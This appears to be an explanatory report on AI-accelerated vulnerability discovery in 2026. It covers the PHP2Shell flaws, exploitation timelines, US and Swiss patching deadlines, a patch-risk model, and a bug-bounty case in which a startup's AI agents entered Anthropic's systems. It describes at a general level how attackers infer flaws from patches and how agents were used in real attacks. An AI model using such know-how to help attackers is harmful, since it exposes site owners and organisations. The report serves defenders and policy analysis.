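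The companies write that the weaknesses "have always existed", which fits the definitional reading. The case doesn't fit the empirical reading, because the methods were public and specialists had every reason to look for weaknesses in them. No bank or hospital could have been expected to find what the specialists had missed.

The remedy is to replace the methods with newer American standards, called post-quantum cryptography because they are designed to withstand quantum computers. These use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Three days earlier, eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed a faster change in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

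Replacing a method takes much longer than installing a patch, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years on the change but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and to finish their critical systems sooner. Most organisations will have to wait for their suppliers. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, the change will not protect messages that somebody recorded before it.

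## The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Security researchers had found the flaws with AI's help and had spent about two months preparing the response in secret, but news of the flaws leaked a day early. The dates are unusually well documented, so for most of the period we can tell who knew about the flaws and what a site owner could have done.

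When someone opens a page on a typical WordPress site, a PHP program on the site's server fetches the text and puts the page together. About 70% of websites work this way, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), including those built with Drupal, Joomla and MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The flaws were in PHP itself, so a site was exposed even if its own code was secure, as The Hacker News pointed out. An attacker needed no password and could steal data, change pages or leave a back door for later.

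### Who found the flaws and how old they were

Both flaws are errors in how PHP manages memory, a type of error programmers have known about for decades. They affect every version since 5.4, which came out in 2012, so some sites had been open to attack for 14 years.

According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published on the day of the fixes, the security company Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the flaws. Another company, Wiz, independently found both. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the audits used OpenAI and Google models. According to Wiz, the models did much of the work of finding the flaws and turning them into working attacks. People chose the target and coordinated the response, and PHP's maintainers led the repair. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, adds that AI helped test the fixes.

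Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers until researchers using AI built working attacks from it in two weeks. The faulty code is much older than that, so the two years presumably date from when somebody first noticed PHP malfunctioning. If so, developers had seen a symptom without knowing it was dangerous, and a site owner could not have learned much from the symptom.

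OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did. This may be true, but it is hard to establish because, as the RAND data showed, private holders can keep a flaw secret for years. A spy agency could have used these two sparingly without anyone noticing. The earliest reported attempt to exploit them was on 17 October, well after the researchers had told PHP's maintainers.

### The leak

The finders and the maintainers had agreed to publish nothing until the fixes were ready, and they planned to disclose the flaws on 22 October. Details leaked on 20 October, and the fixes came out at about 14:00 UTC the next day.

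Some attackers tried the flaws even earlier. Amazon runs decoy servers to attract and record attacks. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Amazon's finding that somebody tried to use the flaws against one of these decoys on 17 October, from an address that hid the sender's identity. Amazon does not know how the attacker had heard of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. More attempts followed in the early hours of the 21st, and they differed enough to suggest several attackers. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached OffSeq's own decoys about 16 hours before the fixes.

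Kelly (2026) reports in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that a working exploit was online before the fixes. Security agencies told organisations to patch at once or take their systems offline, but no patch was available until 14:00 UTC. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, names the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. These precautions do not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

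Administrators also suggested settings to each other that might reduce the risk in the meantime. Gina Peter Banyard, one of PHP's core developers, replied that only an update would work, and added, "I sadly know too much."

| Period | Who knew of the flaws | What a site owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to summer 2026 | Nobody, as far as the public record shows | Nothing aimed at these flaws |
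| About August to 16 October | The finders, PHP's maintainers and invited partners | Nothing, unless invited |
| 17 to 19 October | The same people and probably at least one attacker | Nothing, unless invited |
| 20 October to 14:00 UTC on the 21st | Anyone who followed the leak | Go offline, or try a stopgap |
| After 14:00 UTC on 21 October | Everyone | Install the fix, if one existed for their version or device |

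### How a patch reveals the flaw it fixes

PHP is open-source, so anyone can compare its code before and after a repair and see which lines changed. If the new lines add a check, a reader can infer what the old code was missing, and then has to work out how an outsider could exploit it. An attacker can test ideas on a private, unpatched copy, where no defender will see the failed attempts. Finding the flaw from scratch meant searching an enormous program, but after the repair an attacker can search a short list of changes instead.

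Keeping the source code secret only slows attackers down, because specialists can also compare the finished programs from before and after the repair. A software maker can hide the repair among unrelated changes or describe it vaguely for a few days, but customers need the new code, and attackers can be customers too. Stopgap advice to switch off a feature has a similar drawback, because it shows attackers where to look for the flaw.

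PHP2Shell leaked before it was patched, so attackers already had clues, but the patch confirmed which rumours were right. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the patch was released. Wiz published technical details the same day and the press covered the story widely, so nobody can say how much of that activity came from people reading the patch.

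An attacker who knows where a flaw is still needs an attack that works on a particular server. PHP exists in many slightly different builds, and an attack made for one often fails on another. Wiz wrote that with AI "this is no longer a barrier". Dozens of experts thought that most attacks would still need tailoring to the target, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Both views can be true if AI makes the tailoring easy, but in the first week it was evidently still too hard for most attackers. Wiz later reported few attempts and no public exploit that worked against whichever server an attacker chose, although partners had privately shown it exploits that worked on a variety of targets.

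### The attacks that succeeded

Attackers had made millions of attempts by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). An attempt takes almost no effort, however, and far fewer are known to have succeeded. On 24 October Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, published evidence that an attacker had run commands on one of Karimi's decoy servers. By 29 October the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successes. GreyNoise also relies heavily on decoys, so some of these may not have involved real victims.

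Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes the largest campaign on record. Greig, who interviewed the company, puts the number of compromised firewalls at 24. The attacker, apparently Chinese, started with about 19,000 firewalls reachable from the internet, narrowed them to 240 by country and software version, and got into one in ten. Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October. The attacker only left a back door on 22 of the firewalls. The other two seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and the attacker went on to steal credentials and map the internal network there.

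Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. This shows that the attacker had AI tools available, but not which steps the AI carried out. The account also comes from only one company, which made the discovery with an AI product it sells. CISA declined to comment on the account.

The flaws in these firewalls are hard to classify as known or unknown. The PHP flaws had been public for two or three days, and a free fix was available. But PHP was a component of the firewall maker's software, so the owners presumably had to wait for the company's own update, and it is unclear from public accounts whether one existed by the 23rd. The attacker also combined PHP2Shell with a separate Linux flaw to take full control. Still, according to Dream, the attacker got in through an exposed management interface, the same mistake the FortiGate owners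 had made in January. Taking that interface off the internet, as the Swiss NCSC recommends, would probably have kept this attacker out even without a patch.

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers also reached a European government body's password hashes, which are scrambled copies of passwords, and the secrets behind its second login step. There were signs that they had used an AI agent. An organisation in this position has to replace the exposed credentials as well as install the update, because the update doesn't invalidate credentials the attackers already hold.

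Mass exploitation had not followed by the end of October, and on 3 December Irei was still asking whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. One explanation for the limited damage, which Tsai's roundup credits to the computer scientist Steve Bagley, is that the attack depends on the server behaving predictably. A test machine with no other visitors is predictable, but on a busy website other people's requests keep disturbing the conditions. This would also explain why the attack worked on decoys and firewalls, which get little ordinary traffic. If Bagley is right, Wikipedia was in less danger than a small firm's website with few visitors.

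### How quickly sites updated

The security company Qualys counted about 156 million PHP installations and found that their owners had patched 199,000 of them, or 0.13%, within 12 hours of disclosure.

The true share of protected sites was probably higher. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) warns that PHP's version number can make a server look more or less secure than it is. A patched server running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, may still show an old number, because Ubuntu adds repairs to the version it already ships. If Qualys relied on version numbers, it missed these patched servers. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had also helped prepare protections before the disclosure, and these could block attacks on sites whose owners had done nothing. Twelve hours is also a short time to install updates, and in Switzerland the period ran from 4 p.m. to 4 a.m.

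Even so, the figure is so low that the true one could be much higher and still be worrying. Large hosting companies could patch quickly. DreamHost had updated its entire network by the next day, which protected even customers who had not heard of PHP2Shell. Operators on their own had a harder time, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked.

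Many servers also run PHP versions older than the four release lines that the ready-made updates covered. Their owners had to get a fix from another supplier, adapt one themselves, or move to a newer version and risk breaking their websites.

CISA added the flaws to its list of those under attack on 26 October and gave federal agencies three days to patch. The deadline fell eight days after the fixes came out and five days after the main wave of firewall break-ins ended. By then, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, had reported another PHP flaw that would not get an emergency patch, and on the same day attackers had exploited a flaw in Brotli, a widely used Google program for compressing data.

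### Quick patching and the luck of who looked first

October can be seen as a victory for defenders who followed Schütz's advice. Researchers found the flaws, the maintainers fixed them, the big hosts updated within a day, and the disaster did not happen. Anyone who installed the fix promptly was safe from the attacks of the following weeks, including those by attackers who learned about the flaws from the patch.

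The update figures weaken this account somewhat. If well over 90% of installations were still vulnerable after 12 hours, and attackers took over very few of them, quick patching cannot be the main reason the damage was limited. The difficulty of the attack must have protected many installations, and Cloudflare's filters probably helped too, but a future flaw may be easier to exploit.

Who found the flaws first mattered more, and PHP's users had no say in who searched its code. The filters and the finished patch existed because Calif and Wiz found the flaws first and reported them. If a ransomware gang had found them in August, it could have spent weeks tailoring attacks against sites that had installed every available update.

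Defenders may also have been only slightly ahead of attackers. Nobody reported the danger for 14 years, and then two teams independently found the same flaw, apparently within months of each other. Criminals can use similar models. Amazon concluded that "an embargo protects defenders only until someone else finds the same bug."

Site owners did have some influence, since they could go offline for a day, keep their management pages off the internet, or choose who looked after their site. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for future cases, which lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. A dental practice will not get early notice under such a plan, but it can rent its website from a large hosting company that might.

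## The advice to install critical updates within 24 hours

A month after the PHP fixes, the NCSC advised companies to install critical security updates for internet-facing systems as soon as possible, and "no later than 24 hours after release".

Installing critical updates within 24 hours is a recommendation, not a legal duty. The Swiss duty to report attacks within 24 hours is a separate rule. The recommendation is second in a list of six, after reducing the number of systems on the internet. It doesn't apply to purely internal systems, and updates that aren't critical can wait.

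The 24 hours start when the maker releases the update, even on a weekend, so a firm that hears about it ten hours later has 14 hours left. The NCSC did not define "critical". The word could refer to flaws that the maker labels critical, flaws that score high on the usual severity scale, or flaws that attackers are already using. A company that picks the widest of these meanings will have far more updates to install within 24 hours than one that picks the narrowest.

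### American and British deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, is a compulsory order to civilian federal agencies. CISA gave as one reason that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and the first attack. Each flaw gets a deadline according to four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have used?
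- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a CVE number, so an agency mainly has to work out which of its systems are exposed. The deadlines below come from Netzer's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

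| On CISA's list? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
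| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

The shortest American deadline is three days, compared with one day in Switzerland. The bigger difference is that CISA (2026) also tells agencies what to put off. The NCSC wants all critical updates on exposed systems installed within a day, whereas an American agency can leave some flaws inside its network until the next major upgrade, which may be years away. Even so, CISA has become much stricter since 2019, when *BOD 19-02* allowed 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and gave agencies three working days to return a plan explaining what was delaying any overdue repair.

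Nobody knows yet how many agencies can meet the new deadlines, which become binding on 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't. AI agents make this a sensible assumption for everyone. Under that assumption, half the rows in the table no longer apply, and three of the four remaining deadlines for exposed systems are three days.

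For the most urgent flaws, American and Swiss advice is nearly the same. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance is that agencies should collect evidence and then apply the patch within 24 hours. But CISA counts from when it adds the flaw to its list. It added the PHP flaws five days after the fixes came out, so the Swiss deadline would have passed four days before the American 24 hours began.

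Under the guidance, agencies must save the contents of a machine's memory before they patch it, because that evidence disappears when the machine loses power. They must then report by the third day whether anyone had got in. The Swiss advice on patching has no equivalent step, and this gap matters because a patch closes the way in but does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Intruders can also pass their access to another group quickly, and *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes attackers who did so in under 30 seconds.

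The best-known British time limit for installing critical updates is 14 days, long set by Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme. Recent British advice has focused more on the volume of updates. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK NCSC, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI quickly uncovers old flaws. The UK NCSC also expects that by 2027 AI tools will increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Its alert on AI agents, which CISA recommends to American defenders, is titled "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster", which is close to the empirical reading of the Swiss cyber chief's argument.

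### How breaches begin

A patch stops only an attacker who needs the flaw it fixes, so its value depends on how many break-ins start with such a flaw.

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly survey of breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). SecureWorld's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) counts 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, including 22,000 confirmed breaches. CSO Online (2026) reports that 31% of the breaches started with exploited flaws and 13% with misused credentials. It was the first time in the survey's 19 years that credentials were not the most common starting point.

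Mandiant used a different sample, its own investigations during 2025, which took more than 500,000 hours. Intruders had exploited a flaw in 32% of the cases where investigators could tell how they got in. The next most common methods were phone calls and messages that tricked an employee (11%), access left by an earlier intruder (10%) and stolen credentials (9%). Email phishing accounted for 6%.

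Verizon pools data from many contributors and Mandiant counts only its own cases, so the close agreement between their surveys on the share of break-ins that exploit flaws is reassuring. If both are right, perfect patching would not prevent about two-thirds of break-ins.

It would leave more than that, because Mandiant counts any flaw with a CVE number as an exploit, including flaws that attackers used before a patch existed. The three it saw most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all unknown when attackers first used them. Errors in an organisation's own software usually have no CVE number, so they presumably belong to the 13% of cases that Mandiant classes as "other". Such errors also make up most of the FBI's list for ARTEX.

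Both surveys end in 2025, months before ARTEX appeared. Mandiant did not think AI directly caused that year's breaches. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers likewise blamed the rise in exploited flaws more on patching backlogs than on AI. So the figures show what defenders faced before agents became common. Agents could shift the mix of attack methods in either direction, since they make it easier both to guess passwords and to work out an attack from a patch.

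### How soon attackers use a flaw

In 2018, attackers took an average of 63 days to start using a flaw, according to a Google measurement cited in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives the latest estimate as minus seven days, meaning that the first attack now comes, on average, a week before the patch.

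Fast patching can still help when the average is negative, because a few extreme cases can pull the average down. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after their patches are released and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch. The average is minus seven days, but an owner who patches within a day is in time for nine of the ten.

The average also leaves out the flaws that nobody attacks. By Google's count, attackers had used well under 1% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Some of the others will be attacked later, but most critical updates probably fix flaws that no criminal will ever use. This is the best argument for CISA's ranking.

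The share of flaws attacked early is more useful than the average. The security company VulnCheck identified 884 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in 2025. Attackers had used about 29% of them on or before the day the CVE entry was published, compared with about 24% in 2024. Owners had at least some time to act on the other 71%. The patch does not always come out the same day as the CVE entry, so the 29% is only a rough measure of how often even a fast patcher would be too late.

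All these figures are based on the first known attack anywhere in the world, but most owners are not the first victim. Mandiant reports that at least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the patch was released in April 2025, and that six more started afterwards. For the flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, Help Net Security counts at least two groups before the patch and three after it. More than half of the identified groups therefore started attacking when a patch was available, even though both flaws were unknown at first. An owner who installed the patch at once would have kept those groups out, but not the earlier ones.

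### How long organisations take

According to Verizon figures reported by CISO Platform, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only finished repairs, so it makes organisations look faster than they were. The typical organisation also had 16 of these flaws to repair, up from 11.

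The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, gives a much shorter median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. This figure seems to treat each affected machine as a separate case, while the 43-day figure measures the time until an organisation has repaired all of them. A company can repair its typical machine in nine days but take 43 to repair the last one, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine to get in.

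Four weeks after CISA put a flaw on its list, 35% of the affected installations were still unpatched, compared with 27% a year earlier. Defenders closed more flaws than ever, but the number of installations with a flaw from the list had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi cites Verizon's suggestion that these figures may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit no organisation can beat while people have to sort, approve and schedule every update. Abbasi concludes that machines should do this work. Qualys sells products for this, but its data support the diagnosis.

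The 24-hour target looks unrealistic. Even organisations with strong patching programmes leave 60% to 70% of these flaws open after seven days, according to CISO Platform.

The comparison is not quite fair to the NCSC. The surveys don't single out internet-facing systems, and a firm with 300 laptops may have only three of those, which is a much smaller job to finish in a day than patching all 303. It is unclear whether organisations patch internet-facing systems any faster. Firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network are among the systems that most need quick updates, but Mandiant finds that organisations often patch them late because a restart can cut off everyone who depends on them.

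A company must also find out about a critical update in time. Mandiant recommends scanning every machine for flaws at least twice a month, but a company that relied on such scans alone could learn of a new flaw two weeks after the patch came out. To meet a 24-hour deadline, it needs an up-to-date list of its exposed products and someone who reads the makers' announcements every day.

### A worked example

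As an illustration, suppose attackers will eventually try a newly published flaw on a particular system, and an attack is equally likely on each day until it happens. The wait for the first attack then follows an exponential distribution. If the mean wait is m days and the owner installs the patch after P days, the chance that the attack comes first is 1 − exp(−P/m).

If the mean wait is ten days, patching after one day instead of 30 lowers this chance from 95% to about 10%. If the mean wait is one day, patching after one day still leaves a chance of about 63%.

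Some attacks also come before any patch exists. If a share u of flaws is attacked this early, the total chance is u + (1 − u)(1 − exp(−P/m)). In the table, u is 30%, close to VulnCheck's figure.

| Owner patches after | Mean wait 10 days | Mean wait 10 days, 30% attacked before the patch | Mean wait 1 day | Mean wait 1 day, 30% attacked before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 95% | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
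| 3 days | 26% | 48% | 95% | 97% |
| 1 day | 10% | 37% | 63% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 3% | 32% | 28% | 50% |

Excluding flaws attacked before a patch is released, meeting the Swiss 24-hour deadline rather than the American three-day one lowers the chance of being attacked before patching. The difference is 16 percentage points when the mean wait for an attack is ten days and 32 points when it is one day. It peaks at about 38 points if AI shortens the mean wait to around two days, and shrinks if attackers become faster still. With a mean wait of six hours, an attack would come before the 24-hour patch 98% of the time, and the three-day patcher would be hardly worse off.

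The risk adds up over a year. Suppose four such flaws turn up in a company's exposed systems, with a mean wait of ten days between a patch's release and an attack, and no attacks before the release. A company that always patches within a day still has a 33% chance of being attacked through at least one of the flaws before patching it. The chance rises to 70% if patching takes three days, and to nearly 100% if it takes 30.

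The model overstates the risk in some ways. It assumes that every flaw attracts an attacker, when most do not, and that an attack on an unpatched system always works, which was plainly untrue of PHP. The 30% is also the share of flaws exploited early against anyone, and those attackers may never have targeted this particular company. On the other hand, the model spreads attacks out, while real ones tend to cluster in the first days after a patch, when attackers have just learned where to look. The percentages therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model does show that the speed of patching has a large effect on the risk after a patch is released and none on the risk before it.

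### When a quick update does harm

Companies that delay updates often have a reason. An update can break the system it is meant to protect, and testing it takes time.

Suppose the owner whose system would be attacked after ten days on average can install an untested patch after one day or a tested one after three. The two extra days raise the chance of an attack before patching by 16 percentage points. If one untested update in 50 causes a failure, and testing would always catch it, the failure would have to do about eight times as much damage as a break-in for testing to be worth the delay. A failure that damaging is hard to imagine for an online shop, though not for a hospital's emergency system.

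However, if attackers only ever try one critical flaw in ten, testing an update first becomes worthwhile once a faulty update does about 80% as much harm as a break-in. So it makes sense to skip the test for flaws that attackers are already using and keep it for many of the others. CISA's ranking allows roughly this, while the NCSC's advice treats all critical flaws alike.

The most famous bad update came from the security company CrowdStrike on 19 July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

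The CrowdStrike outage is an awkward example of the dangers of fast patching, though people often cite it, because the file contained new rules for detecting attacks and did not repair a flaw. CrowdStrike sent it to everyone at once, including customers who had chosen to run older versions of the program, so that precaution did not protect them. The lesson is mainly for makers, who can send an update to a small group first and stop if those machines fail. A customer with two firewalls can do something similar by updating one and watching it for an hour.

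A poisoned update is worse, because it is itself the attack. In 2020 Russian spies hid a back door in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The first of these updates went out in March and the back door was found in December, so even waiting a month to install them would have protected hardly anyone.

Delay helped in 2024, when somebody planted a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in Linux. An engineer noticed it about five weeks after the first bad version, before most Linux systems had adopted it. But that version was an ordinary release, not a critical update. An organisation can wait a few weeks to install ordinary releases, install critical updates quickly, and get most of the protection of both approaches. This fails if attackers control the maker's update system and label their malicious version critical.

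Industrial equipment is harder to update quickly. The controller of a water-treatment plant may run for years between planned stops, and its supplier may refuse to support it after an unapproved update. A 24-hour deadline would be impractical for such a machine. The NCSC's advice covers only internet-facing systems, so the sensible response is to make sure the controller isn't one. The gateway that lets a technician log in from home is covered, but the operator can usually update it without stopping the plant.

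The American law firm Wiley Rein has objected even to three days. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), it calls CISA's deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will treat them as a schedule for every organisation. It also points out that CISA's order doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch, or with those that attackers use before CISA has listed them. The Swiss advice doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch either, but it avoids the second problem because the 24 hours start when the update is released, not when an official lists the flaw.

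### Meeting the deadline without a night shift

Most small firms have nobody to install an update on a Saturday, so the realistic way for them to meet the deadline is to let the product update itself. In July 2026 Microsoft advised Windows customers not to wait with updates, because attackers with AI tools often find flaws within hours. Swiss IT Magazine's *Microsoft* reports that the company recommended automatic "hotpatching", which repairs a program while it is running, so nobody has to schedule a restart. An update that installs itself within eight hours does better in every column of the table than one that an employee takes a day to install.

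Automatic updating means trusting the software's maker, which is uncomfortable after Orion and CrowdStrike. But a dental practice cannot inspect an update itself, so waiting a week helps only if other people discover a problem in that time.

Large organisations have the staff but need more approvals. An administrator may know on Friday evening that a gateway needs an update but lack permission to cut off 2,000 users. CISA advises organisations to approve containment steps before an incident and name the people who may take them. Management has to make those decisions, and Swiss management may not be ready to. Swissinfo's *Swiss companies are not ready for AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) reports on a study that found company boards were lagging behind on the threat.

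If an organisation can't install the patch in time, CISA suggests temporarily shielding the system or taking it off the internet. Inside Privacy notes that under CISA's order, taking a system offline can also extend the deadline. If a flaw gives attackers total control and they can automate its use, but they aren't yet known to have used it, the deadline moves from three days to 60. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline stays at three days, because an intruder may already be inside the network.

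An attacker can get in well before the 24 hours are up, as in the invented example of the dental practice. Its remote-access vendor released a patch at six on Friday evening, so under the NCSC's advice the practice had until six on Saturday evening to install it. The agent got in at three on Saturday morning, 15 hours before the deadline. An IT person who came in at nine that morning to install the patch would have met the deadline but been six hours too late. An automatic update on Friday night would have kept the agent out, if the vendor offered one and the practice had left it switched on.

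## Protection where no update exists

On 26 October 2026 the Washington Post reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a months-old security startup, had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours through flaws in business software bought from other companies. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays the newspaper's account of Cathedral's draft report, which says the agents could reach data including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

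Anthropic confirmed a smaller breach, saying the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic account records. They had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which presumably aren't counted in the 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

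Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, and the two companies disagree about whether it followed the rules. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not disclose everything it had done and exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral says it accessed the absolute minimum of data (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Both could be right, since a tester can read very little data and still leave steps out of the report. Neither company is neutral, because Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic was less than a month from its stock-market debut. One of Cathedral's founders also reportedly had a part in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic.

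### What "no vulnerability" means for a customer

If Anthropic's account is accurate, its own software withstood several days of attack, which is about the best evidence of "no vulnerability" that an outsider can get. The agents still got in, so Schütz's claim holds only if "a system" includes every product connected to it. A company would then have to vouch for code that it cannot read or repair and, in most cases, cannot test without permission.

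The flaws were probably previously unknown and in widely used products. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that several companies use the software and that Anthropic switched it off until the supplier confirmed a fix. This suggests that Anthropic had no update to install when it learned of the problem. But as Chowdhary points out, nobody has named the suppliers or described the flaws, so an old flaw that the supplier had neglected is also possible. Other customers therefore cannot tell from the public accounts whether they were exposed too.

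Anthropic could still decide which products to connect, what each could reach, and how quickly to disconnect one. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He called the risk from connected third-party applications an enormous problem for everyone, but also thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026).

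Most official advice other than patching consists of decisions like these. The table combines the main recommendations of the Swiss NCSC, CISA and the FBI.

| Measure | Flaws it can stop an attacker from using | Effect on an attacker who is already inside |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer internet-facing systems | Every kind of flaw in the systems the owner takes offline, but not trust in a supplier or employee | None |
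| Multi-factor authentication or passkeys | Weak passwords, and people's stolen ones | Some, if internal logins require it too |
| Least privilege | None | Limits what a stolen account or hijacked program can do |
| Separated networks | None | Limits which machines the attacker can reach |
| Detection of unusual behaviour | None | Tells the defenders that somebody is there |
| Fast or automatic containment | None | Cuts off the accounts and machines the attacker is using |
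| Regular penetration tests | Weak passwords, wrong settings, missing patches and errors in the owner's own software, if the owner then fixes them | Can reveal routes through the network in advance |

Least privilege, separated networks, detection and containment work as well against an undiscovered flaw as against a well-known one, although they do not keep attackers out.

### Fewer systems and stronger logins

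An agent cannot attack a login page it cannot reach. Where a system has to stay online, the NCSC suggests restricting who can connect, either by country or with an "allow list" of approved addresses. Filtering by country is weaker, because attackers can rent a server in a country the filter allows. The FortiGate attacker's server was in Switzerland, so a Swiss firm that blocked all foreign traffic would still have let the server connect.

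Good evidence supports hiding management pages in particular, because doing so would probably have stopped both the FortiGate attacker, who needed a weak password, and the attacker who used the PHP flaws against firewalls in October.

*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal that goes further, from Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems. Roth argues for "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to the capabilities people need for their jobs. He reasons that it is now practical for agents to study what skilled intruders used to ignore, even forgotten web addresses and archived versions of a company's site. This is more a forecast than a measurement, though the neglected systems in the FBI's ARTEX alert fit it well.

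Organisations first need to find out what is exposed. In its December notice, the FBI tells them to list every application reachable from the internet, however minor. Some of these have to stay online, such as online shops or the forms that the University of Lugano's applicants needed.

Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity beyond the password, so a guessed or stolen password is not enough. Passkeys replace the password with a secret key stored on the user's device. The key works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page can't steal it. The best evidence for these measures is again the FortiGate campaign, whose attacker tried only devices that asked for a password alone. The FBI also found saved replies on attackers' servers from victims' systems refusing access to a visitor who was not signed in. Agents evidently run into such barriers, although the replies don't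 show how many they later got past.

A second login step does not protect against a flaw that lets an attacker skip the login. The criminals whose plan Google disrupted in May planned to use a flaw that bypassed the second step itself. A second step also doesn't help when the account belongs to a program, such as a backup service, because a program cannot confirm its identity on a phone. The ConnectWise attackers used a program's credential. The FBI recommends replacing programs' permanent credentials with ones that expire quickly and permit only a specific task. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* explains why this should slow agents down. The spies who used Claude in 2025 repeatedly collected credentials, tested them and moved on with whichever worked, and an expired credential breaks that cycle.

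### Limiting the damage

An organisation has to consider what an intruder could do inside its systems because it is unlikely to remove every flaw. Suppose a company has 40 internet-facing systems, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that an agent can find and use. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Halving the risk for every system would take a great deal of work and lower that chance only to 64%. Taking 30 of the 40 systems offline instead would lower it to 40%.

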